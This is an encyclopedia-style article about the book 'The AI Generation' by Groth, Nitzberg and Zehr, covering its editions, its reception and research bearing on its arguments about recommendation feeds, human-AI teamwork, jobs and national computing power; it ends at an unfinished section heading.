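# "The AI Generation" by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Dan Zehr

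## The book, its first edition and its reception

*The AI Generation: Shaping Our Global Future with Thinking Machines* is a book by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, with Dan Zehr, about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. It is written for general readers. Pegasus Books, a New York publisher, released it in August 2021. It is the updated and retitled edition of *Solomon's Code: Humanity in a World of Thinking Machines*, which Pegasus published in November 2018.

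The authors argue that people are handing more of their decisions to machines, and that this is changing what they value, whom they trust and who holds power. Groth and Nitzberg expect the change to benefit people overall, provided humans and machines each do what they do best, a partnership they call "symbio-intelligence". They want a global charter of rights for AI, a "Digital Magna Carta", to help bring this about.

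Groth is a strategist who advises companies and teaches in business schools. Around the time of the first edition, he was a professor at Hult International Business School, where he directed the digital futures programme. He had also founded Emergent Frontiers Group, which advises senior executives on global economic and technological trends, according to the World Economic Forum's *Olaf Groth*. Porchlight Books' *About Olaf Groth*, a later biography, lists him at both Hult and the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. Nitzberg has a background in computer science. He studied AI at MIT, took a doctorate at Harvard and directed computer vision products at A9, an Amazon company. He is executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. Zehr, an economics reporter, has a smaller credit on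 the first edition's title page, which reads "with Dan Zehr", and librarians catalogue him as a contributor.

Groth explained the old title in a 2019 episode of *Tell Me More*, a Tufts Now podcast produced by the university where he earned his doctorate. King Solomon, he said, was famous for wise decisions and grew rich, but then made bad ones and lost his wealth and "his country or his son's country, as it were". Groth's lesson was that societies should think ahead about the problems a data-driven economy may create, so that they avoid Solomon's later mistakes.

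In the same conversation, Groth said the book drew on about 100 interviews with entrepreneurs, policymakers, academics, media professionals and other experts. One interviewee, the American chess grandmaster Patrick Wolff, talked about what strong players can do when they team up with a chess computer. The research also covered BrainQ, an Israeli company whose algorithms look for neurons that have stopped firing at each other, to help injured people regain lost functions. Interviews like these give a book breadth and help authors compare countries. They are weaker evidence that a product works, since founders have good reason to be hopeful about their companies, and Groth did not explain how he and Nitzberg chose the interviewees.

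Both editions have the same eight chapters. The first, "Where Human Meets Machine", opens with a short story about Ava, a 29-year-old woman in 2034, whose AI assistant helps run her life on the day a doctor warns her that she is likely to develop cancer. "A New Power Balance" comes next. In "Think Symbiosis" the authors explain their idea of partnership and ask how AI affects a person's sense of self and freedom to change their beliefs. Two chapters cover geopolitics, and an unsigned reader's guide to the first edition, *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* (2019), is useful on both. "Frontiers of a Smarter World" sorts countries and companies into types, such as the "Castle Countries" (Russia and Western Europe) and the "Improv Artists" (Nigeria, Indonesia, India and Barbados). "The Race for Global AI Influence" discusses the United States, China, Russia and the European Union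 in turn. "Pandora's Box" is the longest chapter, at 48 pages in the first edition, and "Life and love in 2035" is the shortest, at 14. The last, "A World Worth Shaping", contains the charter and discusses the international bodies that might support it.

### What changed in 2021

Pegasus describes the book as "an update edition" but does not list the updates. Comparing the book's contents list with that of Groth and Nitzberg's *Solomon's code* (2018) partly shows what changed. The e-book retailer Perlego shows the list for *The AI Generation*, and a Munich library scanned the contents page of *Solomon's code*.

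| | *Solomon's Code* | *The AI Generation* |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 6 November 2018, hardback | 10 August 2021, paperback |
| Length in retail listings | 288 pages | 288 pages |
| Foreword and introduction | Yes | Yes |
| Chapters | Eight | Eight, with the same titles in the same order |
| Afterword | Yes, from page 259 | Yes |
| Postscript | No | Yes |
| Index | No | Yes |

The afterword is from the first edition, but the postscript and the index are new. *Books by James Stavridis*, a page on the site of the distributor, Simon & Schuster, credits the foreword of *The AI Generation* to Stavridis, a retired American admiral. The first edition also had a foreword, of about four pages, but its contents page does not name the writer. The two forewords are probably the same, because publishers usually keep a foreword when they reissue a book in paperback, but the catalogue records do not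 confirm this.

Anything Groth and Nitzberg wanted to add after 2018 would most likely be in the postscript, but neither the publisher's description nor the booksellers' pages give its subject or length. It follows the acknowledgments and the note about the authors, which suggests that it was added to a finished book. The page counts are little help. The hardback has 283 numbered pages, including the preliminary ones, which leaves five spare in a volume of 288. A postscript and an index would hardly fit into five pages, so either Pegasus reset the text for the paperback or the booksellers are repeating the old figure.

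The opening of chapter 1 is better evidence of how much the book was revised. In the updated edition, the authors still ask what will happen "fifteen years from now" and then tell a story set in 2034, which fits a book from 2018 or 2019. If they had rewritten the chapter for 2021, they would probably have moved Ava's story to 2036. Groth and Nitzberg may have revised other chapters more heavily, but the unchanged titles and date suggest a light revision with a new piece at the end.

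Booksellers disagree about when the paperback came out. BookCurl, a British shop, gives 5 November 2020, while Barnes & Noble and The Book Company give 10 August 2021. The Book Company's listing draws on data from Simon & Schuster, the distributor, which is better placed than a retailer to know the date, so August 2021 is the better date to use. BookCurl's date may come from an earlier plan that the shop never corrected. The Book Company's page address still contains the title *Solomon's Code* beside the paperback's ISBN, which would fit a plan to reissue the book under its old name.

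Perlego dates the e-book of *The AI Generation* to 2018 and gives its ISBN as 9781681779355, the same number the British Library lists for Groth, Nitzberg and Zehr's *Solomon's code* (2018). The Australian bookseller Angus & Robertson also sells *The AI Generation* as an e-book dated 6 November 2018. Pegasus seems to have put the new title on the existing e-book and left the old date. A citation to "*The AI Generation* (2018)" therefore results from a cataloguing accident, and a postscript is a safer sign of the later edition than the year.

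OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost sixteen months after the paperback and four years after the first edition. ChatGPT made the general public familiar with generative AI, systems that produce text, images, code or other content. Readers can test the book's arguments against generative AI, but the book is not a study of the subject. The authors' later comments on ChatGPT and its successors appear in articles and interviews.

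Ava's story gives a sense of how such a test might go. She works at a film studio where AI analyses audiences and distils narratives that guide the plots, while she supplies the emotional content, the imagery and the storyboards. Generative systems now draft storyboards and imagery on request, so this division between machine and human work was soon out of date. The authors' portrayal of her assistant was more accurate. It speaks in the voice of a former boyfriend, and when a cheering message arrives in her father's favourite words, she does not check whether he sent it or the software composed it. Cloned voices and machine-written messages have since made that uncertainty common.

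### Reception

The main professional review is of the first edition, *Solomon's Code*. The American book-trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* ran the one-paragraph review on 10 September 2018, two months before the book's publication. The reviewer called the analysis "nuanced" and thought it astute to compare China's social credit system, which scores citizens on their conduct, with the Los Angeles Police Department's predictive policing. The review also mentions the use of IBM's Watson computer in medical diagnosis and an interview with a New York University philosopher about consciousness.

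The reviewer called the charter "a noble, if perhaps overly idealistic goal" and, more sharply, said the authors "occasionally strain credulity with overly optimistic projections", citing how little effect they expected AI to have on employment. The short review didn't argue for either complaint, but a buyer would want to know about both because they concern the book's main proposal and one of its most important forecasts.

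The publicity for *The AI Generation* quotes this favourable review without its two reservations. FoxTale Book Shoppe reproduces the publisher's "Praise for The AI Generation", which begins with a shortened version of the review, written about the earlier edition. The excerpt keeps the description of the book's subject and the compliment about nuance. It then omits three sentences, including the one about the charter, and the first half of a fourth. In the original, that fourth sentence begins with the strained credulity and moves, after the word "but", to the authors' "positive outlook". The excerpt presents the second half as a complete sentence, with a capital letter and no ellipsis. Simon & Schuster's page for *Solomon's Code* has the same shortened text, so the cut was not made specially for the new edition. Publishers often trim reviews, but the new heading also attaches this one to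 a book that the reviewer had not seen.

The endorsements are old as well. All ten on the FoxTale page for *The AI Generation* also appear, word for word, on the distributor's page for *Solomon's Code*, and seven still use the book's first title. The ten endorsers include Shashi Tharoor, an Indian member of parliament and former UN under-secretary-general; Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and Peter Schwartz, head of strategic planning at the software company Salesforce. The page *The AI Generation* on the website of Groth's own firm carries another of the ten endorsements, from the consultant Erik Peterson, who sets the book in an "intensifying race for tech supremacy".

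Publishers solicit such endorsements, which are mostly useful for showing what sort of reader a book appeals to. The endorsers here come largely from business, government and defence. The most specific comment is from Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley and a colleague of Nitzberg's. Goldberg approved of the authors' scepticism about "singularity sensationalism", or excited talk of machines suddenly outrunning human control, and found the case for a new Magna Carta compelling. The Publishers Weekly reviewer disagreed with him about the charter, but the publicity included only Goldberg's opinion.

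The unsigned reader's guide of April 2019 is more independent than any of this, though it is a private blog post and mostly summary. Its writer found the authors optimistic but not utopian, and thought the book deliberately raises more questions than it answers. The comparison of countries impressed the writer most. Philosophical differences, such as the influence of Taoist, Confucian and Communist thought in China, lead societies to view privacy and machines differently, and the writer agreed with Groth and Nitzberg that this makes a universal approach to regulation hard to formulate. The authors had raised this doubt about the charter themselves, and it is more useful than calling the charter "idealistic" because it identifies the obstacle.

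The 2021 edition seems to have received no notable reviews; the praise on the publisher's and booksellers' pages all dates from 2018. It addressed one of the blogger's two complaints by adding an index, which the blogger thought a work of this quality should have. The other complaint, that the references were thin, is more serious in a book based on about 100 conversations, because a reader who doubts a claim has few ways to trace it.

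## Trust, personal choice and human development

The book's argument about personal choice begins with convenience. People let software pick the news they read, the route they drive and the restaurant they go to, and few of these decisions seem worth making themselves. Groth and Nitzberg (2017) summarized what they think happens next in an essay for the Drucker Forum, a management conference. They adapted it from the manuscript of the book's first edition and published it jointly with the strategist Mark Esposito.

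The software infers what a person wants from what that person and apparently similar people have done. Purchases and clicks reveal some values but miss others, such as those someone has suppressed or only recently formed. A system that works from this record therefore holds people to "what we have been" and ignores what they hope to become. It also steers them towards people and opinions like their own. This makes chance meetings and friction rarer, and the authors think people need both in order to change. In Breaker's *Controlling Our Data Before It Controls Us* (2018), an interview about the book, Groth said he would lose the ability to discover things by accident if machines always guided him in a self-reinforcing way.

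The steps are plausible, but the argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. A record of past behaviour also includes a person's changes of mind, and software that updates every day may detect a new interest sooner than an old friend would. Designers can also deliberately add variety. Families and employers hold people to their pasts too, so it is fairer to compare the software with them than with perfect freedom. Groth, Nitzberg and Zehr accept some of this. They look forward to machines that give people honest pointers about their talents, and the reader's guide *Solomon’s Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* quotes their conclusion that "the Machine can make us better humans".

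### Ava's diagnosis and Ava's career

In the first chapter, Groth and Nitzberg illustrate the argument with the story of Ava, set in 2034. She is hungover and would rather skip her cancer screening, but she goes because she would otherwise lose her health insurance. Her doctor tells her that 78% of patients with her combination of biomarkers and genes develop cancer within ten years. If Ava has a child in the next decade, her risk drops to about 13%. A tailored hormone therapy would bring it below 20%. If she does either of these and also has her breasts replaced with prosthetics within eight years, the risk falls to almost nothing.

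These figures are less decisive than they seem. Of 100 women with Ava's markers, 22 would get through the decade without cancer, and the screening cannot show whether she is one of them. The doctor does not say what period the 13% and the 20% cover, so Ava cannot properly compare them with the 78%. The ten years she has to have the protective child are also the years in which the cancer is likely to appear. Nobody raises any of this in the consultation, although a patient would need to know it to choose.

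The forecast gives Ava time to think, whereas her mother learned of her own cancer while pregnant, and the first doctor told her to end the pregnancy. But Ava's choice narrows because of how other people will use the forecast. Her insurer, Blue Star, rewards customers who accept monitoring, and the doctor hands her a waiver that would allow data collection from her refrigerator, toilet and mattress. The full programme would cover her emotional state and the friends she goes out with, and she expects to suffer financially and personally if she does not comply. She also worries that her bosses will find out and ask her to leave or change roles. They do neither in the scene, but the fear alone could make someone live more cautiously.

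A smaller incident that afternoon fits the book's argument better. Ava's financial software suggests moving $2,500 of her savings into shares, because it predicts from her medical and communication data that she will spend less on travel and shopping over the next few months. She agrees with a resigned "Fine". She has not yet decided anything about treatment, but the software is already managing her money on the assumption that she will become a cautious patient.

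Different laws would ease most of the other pressure on Ava. She could have far more freedom with the same 78% forecast if employers couldn't see health forecasts and insurers couldn't use them to set premiums. The cancer plot is mainly a warning about who gets to see a prediction and what they may do with it.

Software also gives Ava some of the best advice of her life. She had accepted a job at a Wall Street bank when her mother persuaded her to consult a program called the Career Navigator. It detected a passion for nature that she had been trying to talk herself out of. She went to work on climate change and spent a year as a park ranger in Tanzania, but the work never fully satisfied her. After another year of doubt, her AI projected a hologram of a working life that excited her, which led her to study writing and directing at New York University. The system worked from her past, yet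 it helped her leave a career she had already chosen, the opposite of what the 2017 essay would lead a reader to expect. The Navigator's first suggestion was only half right, but she could drop it without a penalty, which was not true of the cancer programme.

In a darker story, Ava's college friend Leo got relationship advice from his assistant that led him to doubt he was straight. He could not accept this, and during a depression he killed himself. Ava's assistant told her something similar about her sexuality. She lost her boyfriend, Connor, but came to terms with it and later found a new partner, Emily. In both cases the software upset a person's settled idea of who they were, which is a real danger but a different one from being stuck with an old self.

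Ava's car also takes her to a restaurant that her assistant chose based on her voice and mood, and she does not notice the new destination. When the Breaker interviewer asked about this scene, Groth said that people must always be able to find out how and why a machine decided for them, and that they need opt-out buttons. A button would not have helped Ava, because she did not notice the decision.

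### The Cult of Data

Groth and Nitzberg use the term "Cult of Data" for the habit of treating datasets and algorithms as complete and free of human bias. The assumption of completeness lies behind their worry about the past, because a company that thinks its data is complete has no reason to ask what its customers have not yet shown. As an example of bias, the 2017 essay cites Uber, which faced complaints of racial discrimination when its algorithms used zip codes to predict where riders would be. The essay adds that programmers' histories and their employers' incentives can unintentionally shape an algorithm.

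"The AI Generation" itself sometimes treats AI as less biased than people. In Ava's story, the human career advisers have "engrained biases and imperfect data", while the Navigator apparently has neither. A real Navigator would have learned from records of other people's careers, and those records would contain the advisers' biases. The essay also opens by crediting AI with better decisions and less interference from "complicated, political humans".

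### Feeds that change their users

In August 2019, Groth and Nitzberg took the argument further in a Wired opinion piece, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). A social media feed runs on software that learns by trial and error which posts earn clicks. They wrote that its designers wrongly assumed human tastes are fixed. If tastes can shift, the software can earn more clicks either by finding posts that suit the user or by moving the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The second method makes users "ever more predictable", and Groth and Nitzberg believed it also edges them towards extremes and erodes civility. A notice from Nitzberg's research centre, CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), gives this power over preferences as the reason for "digital clinical trials" before release.

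This does not fit easily with the 2017 essay, in which software keeps people the way they used to be. Both accounts could be true, since the user does not set the direction in either, but they lead to different predictions. If feeds mainly preserve people's tastes, switching one on should not change their opinions.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithm shifted some opinions. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all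 the questions on policy and current events, opinion shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinion back. The researchers' explanation is that people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. That may also be why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect, since its researchers only tested switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, not the reverse.

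This is good evidence that a feed can change what people think and whom they listen to, and that the change can outlast the feed. It is weaker evidence for the claim about extremes, because neither switch affected "affective polarization", the hostility people feel towards the other party, and opinion moved in one political direction. The result also comes from comparing only 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed over the default and may be unusual in other ways.

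Other researchers have changed users' hostility itself by writing their own ranking rules. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 American election. A browser extension used a language model to spot posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and after three days it began to move these posts down the feed or add more of them. People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. The team compares each shift to about three years of change nationally. Nearly three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, which supports Groth, Nitzberg and Zehr's worry about covert influence. But the experiment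 tested the researchers' ranking rather than X's own, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended.

The longest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), comes from Nitzberg's centre. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. One alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no change in well-being, empathy across party lines or support for partisan violence, and participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly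 worse.

An effect of that size is hard to reconcile with the "weapons of mass societal destruction" in the 2019 article. The experiment probably understates what a platform could do, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and everyone else's feeds stayed the same. Clementson (2026) develops the second point in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. People who post learn from a ranking system what will spread, and this changes what is available for anyone to read. An experiment on individual readers cannot detect that change, so the small effect it found is not necessarily an upper limit. However, Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure how large the extra effect is.

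Groth and Nitzberg blamed the pursuit of profit for the harm, but results are mixed on whether a healthier feed reduces the time people spend on a platform. Stalinski and co-authors, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

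The authors have better support for an earlier step in their reasoning, which concerns how software infers what people want from what they do. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. X's algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values. Replies seem to be the main cause. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often wrote them in anger and the algorithm gave them extra weight. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that this was no longer true and that a recent change had sharply reduced such posts. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies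 and the feed reinforce each other, but it gives a concrete example of software treating people's reactions as a sign of what they want.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also counts against the fear in "The AI Generation" that friction would disappear. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, against 5.4% in their chronological ones. Users still saw mostly their own side, though, and much of what comes from the other side seems to be provocation, a kind of friction that is unlikely to help anyone grow.

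Asking people what they want would not solve the problem either. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's algorithm amplified hostile posts that made users feel worse. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead reduced anger and hostility but risked creating echo chambers. The 2017 essay says machines should respect people's aspirations and keep surprising them, but these aims can conflict.

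None of these experiments tested the most original part of the 2019 argument, that feeds make people more predictable. The YouGov poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans favour chronological feeds over algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest users favour the algorithm by 44% to 38%. The feed may have trained heavy users to like it, but it is just as possible that people who already liked it use social media more.

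### Consciousness and conscience

The 2019 article also raises a problem for the "Three Cs", the book's distinction between cognition, consciousness and conscience in machines. Cognition is the ability to process information and solve problems, consciousness is awareness, or having experiences, and conscience is a sense of right and wrong that restrains action. The authors warn that a machine with consciousness but no conscience would be an "artificial sociopath". The publisher's description of Groth and Nitzberg's first edition also links consciousness to conscience, describing machines with "some sort of consciousness, and thus will also need a conscience".

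The inference behind "thus" is too strong. A human sociopath is dangerous because he understands other people well enough to use them and feels no remorse. A machine can be dangerous in the same way if it has that understanding, which is a cognitive ability, and lacks any restraint. Whether it has experiences makes no difference to its victims. Groth and Nitzberg gave an example themselves when they wrote that Facebook's "click maximizer" had reconfigured society without apparent intent to deceive. Nobody thinks that program was conscious. It pursued a narrow goal and had no way to detect the damage.

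A defender of the Three Cs could reply that real conscience involves guilt and sympathy, which only a conscious being can feel. But then an unconscious system could never develop a conscience, and people would have to restrain it from outside, however clever it became. Consciousness would still matter, because a machine that could suffer might have claims on its owners. Even so, anyone who waits for signs of awareness before worrying about a machine's conduct will start too late.

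### Bonds with machines

Ava grows attached to a machine that nobody in the story describes as conscious. She kisses her assistant on her first night out with her film-school classmates. Most people in her world trust machines with critical decisions, but they want a doctor in the room.

Ava's AI assistant mostly connects her with other people. When its sensor picks up her anxiety, it phones her mother, and it can alert a "Swarm" of friends and relatives who respond when she needs comfort. Over lunch her mother gives almost the same advice as the doctor and the AI, yet Ava finds it far more convincing. A companion chatbot, by contrast, offers only its own company rather than putting the user in touch with other people.

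Many specialists expect AI to weaken the abilities people use in their relationships. *Being Human in 2035* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2025) collected predictions from 301 experts on 12 human traits and capacities. They expected mostly negative change in nine of them by 2035, including social and emotional intelligence. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and they are better evidence of concern about AI than of harm from it.

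## Work and power when machines do more of the thinking

To answer the fear that AI will weaken people, Groth and Nitzberg propose symbio-intelligence, which divides work between humans, machines and other natural intelligence. On the Tufts Now podcast in 2019, Groth said that machines calculate, recognise patterns and make recommendations, while people imagine, plan, form theories and devise strategies. People also coach, mentor and counsel one another, which he thought machines could not yet do because they do not share the human experience of success, failure and heartbreak. If he is right about these strengths, and if they complement each other, a person working with a machine should do better than either alone.

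Groth's example came from the chess grandmaster Patrick Wolff, who told him that humans would never again beat chess computers, but that watching a player paired with a computer was "like watching gods play". In Groth's view, the computer supplies processing power and promising moves, while the human has a vision of the winning position. He was still using the example in a 2025 interview with the consulting firm Capgemini to show executives how AI could help them with strategy.

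### Does a chess engine still need a human?

Chess players call a human paired with an engine a centaur. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Chess engines then became much stronger. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reports that, as a result, skill at ordinary chess came to matter less to centaurs, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines came to matter more. A human who overrules a far stronger engine on a particular move is more likely to make the choice worse than to improve it.

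Correspondence chess is a useful case for examining what people still contribute when they work with machines. Players have days to think about a move and may use engines, so each game is between two human-engine teams, or "centaurs". Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In 1996 he had won a tournament with a margin of nine. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, attributes the change to engines built on neural networks. In one game of the final, he tried a slow plan that he believed the engines could not foresee, and spent 37 moves getting a single black pawn to move forward. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for a draw under the rules. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw.

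Winning has not become easier since. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) reported to the International Correspondence Chess Federation that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws.

Two centaurs could each be slightly stronger than an unaided engine and still draw, because good defence usually holds in chess. But if human vision gave a large advantage, some players would have more of it than others, and they would win games. The best evidence that a smaller advantage is possible comes from Shoresh's own experiment. He combined a program that imitates human players with a strong engine and found that the pair had high potential to do better than either alone. But it is hard to know which program to trust on a given move. Shoresh trained a neural network to choose between them, and it chose better than a chess expert did, so a machine may take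 over that job too.

### Teams outside chess

Ciancarini and Pareschi give formulas for two meanings of "better together". Let P be performance, H the human and A the AI. Augmentation is P(H+A) − P(H), the pair's gain over the human alone. Synergy, which Groth's claim about the future of work depends on, is P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the pair's gain over whichever partner does better alone. A doctor who makes fewer mistakes with an AI has gained from augmentation, but if the AI alone would have made fewer still, there is no synergy.

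Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, however, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers themselves checked only a small sample of the agents' work. Their conventional 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

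The 2024 results also help explain what happened in chess. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs did 0.46 standard deviations better than the better partner working alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and 0.54 worse when the AI was. AI is becoming the stronger partner at more tasks, so it should become harder for pairs to outperform their better member.

Vaccaro and colleagues did, however, find more augmentation and more synergy when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is what Groth and Nitzberg recommend. The comparison was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that most of them had overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling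 them how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people received this feedback and with negative synergy when they did not. People seem to need practice at telling when a machine is wrong, and a short experiment may give them too little.

### Theory, strategy and care

Groth's list of human abilities has aged less well than his advice to divide the work. He said in 2019 that a machine "cannot develop theory or strategy" and can only calculate faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean. Fast calculation alone cannot settle such a question,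 because the proof has to cover infinitely many cases. It also requires choosing an approach and working out a series of intermediate results, which is strategy in Groth's own sense of finding a way from one point to another.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a kind of strategy more directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight open-ended problems like those AI developers work on, and measured how well the models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt as the human standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching the same score with less than half the computing power. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

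In *TasteVal*, people still set the problem. They may stay ahead of machines for longer at choosing which problems deserve the effort, but that is hard to test. Anthropic built a benchmark from researchers' scores for model-written research proposals, so a model does well by matching the researchers' preferences, whether or not the research would have worked.

Groth's argument about care and mentoring depends on shared experience, and a mathematical proof is no evidence about that. Machines can pass on knowledge. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite grandmasters performed better after studying ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a chess program. But a mentor also notices when a pupil is about to give up, and may recommend the pupil to an employer. It is still unclear how much of this people will accept from a machine, and how well it will work. Even if people remain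 better at care, it will replace lost jobs only if somebody pays for it, and families now do much of it unpaid.

### Jobs

In 2019 Groth expected AI's effect on work to be "a net positive" eventually, but he worried about the years before that because politicians and executives were spending little time on defining new kinds of job. The Publishers Weekly reviewer said the book plays down job losses, and that criticism is therefore only partly fair to his wider view. Groth gave no date for his forecast, so current figures can't refute it, but the difficult transition should already be visible.

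Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests but does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

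The trend in the Philippines seems to be the opposite. The country's industry association says its contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026). Both reports could be correct, since employers may be moving work to cheaper countries while the global total shrinks. The association also counts firms other than call centres, and it has an interest in making the industry look healthy.

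Some employers are much more direct about replacing people. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Block, an American financial technology company, planned to cut 40% of its 10,000 staff and have AI tools do more of the work. The same article described a different mood in the United Arab Emirates, which has long looked to automation to make up for its small population. The country has about 1.3 million citizens and 10 million foreign residents. In 2022 Groth and two colleagues wrote a briefing on "symbio-intelligent jobs" for the Emirati prime minister's office, according to Cambrian Futures, his advisory firm. Automation may well suit a country with few citizens, but a foreign worker who loses a job there may also lose the right to stay.

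Groth is still worried about the transition. In the Capgemini interview, he said the United States lacked the educational infrastructure to retrain tens of millions of workers. The evidence from call centres supports his worry, particularly about pay, but it cannot show whether better jobs will follow.

### Data, chips and power

Groth, Nitzberg and Zehr also argue in "The AI Generation" that these changes give power to the "digital barons", roughly ten American and Chinese companies that hold most of the data, computing power and AI talent. Groth and Nitzberg's *Solomon's Code* names Google, Facebook, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The usual argument for the importance of data is that a popular service collects more of it, uses it to improve its software and so attracts more users, until no newcomer can catch up.

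*The AI Generation* extends the worry to whole countries. It uses the term "data colonialism" for outside powers reshaping the economy and society of countries that lack an AI strategy. For example, a foreign platform might collect data on a country's shoppers, develop its products abroad and sell them there, so that the profits and the important decisions end up outside the country.

Generative AI has weakened the argument about data. OpenAI began without a search engine, an online shop or a social network, and trained its early language models largely on text from the open web. It still overtook companies that knew far more about their users, but it needed an enormous amount of computing power to do so, much of it from Microsoft. The barons' computers and money now look like a stronger source of power than their customer records. The original argument still holds in fields such as medicine,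 where the useful records are private and data remains scarce.

Groth's emphasis has shifted in the same direction. In 2025 he still called data "the fuel for everything" and predicted "data wars", but he also told Capgemini to expect national or regional computing centres in the EU, the Gulf states, North America and China. He thought technology's share of the energy budget might rise from 1–2% to 20% or more. He gave no date or calculation, so this is best read as a warning that electricity could become a limit too.

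Chips and electricity are scarce in a way that data often is not, because a dataset can be copied without taking it from its owner. After thieves stole $11.4 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips, a San Francisco television station asked Groth in November 2026 to explain why the chips are a target.

He now advises governments to secure their own computing power. In August 2025 he argued in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Germany's room for manoeuvre depended partly on "compute sovereignty", or national control of computing power. In May 2026 he gave similar advice to Kazakhstan, where he sits on the president's council on AI development. In August 2026 he said that a single-chamber parliament would speed up Kazakhstan's decisions and make the country more competitive in technology. This is an odd recommendation from an author who worries about concentrated power, because a second chamber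 can delay a bad surveillance law as well as a good investment.

Others doubt that most countries can achieve such control. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders to secure access to the best systems rather than try to own every model and data centre. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that only the United States and China can come close to controlling the whole AI production system. In March 2026, Groth described India as a "third pole" of the AI economy, with the Global South behind it. India could become that as a market and a source of talent while still depending on foreign chips. For Germany or Kazakhstan, the realistic aim is probably enough domestic computing power to keep essential services running and to bargain with suppliers. A data centre on national soil gives a country less control than it seems to if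 a foreign company operates it.

### The American, Chinese and European models

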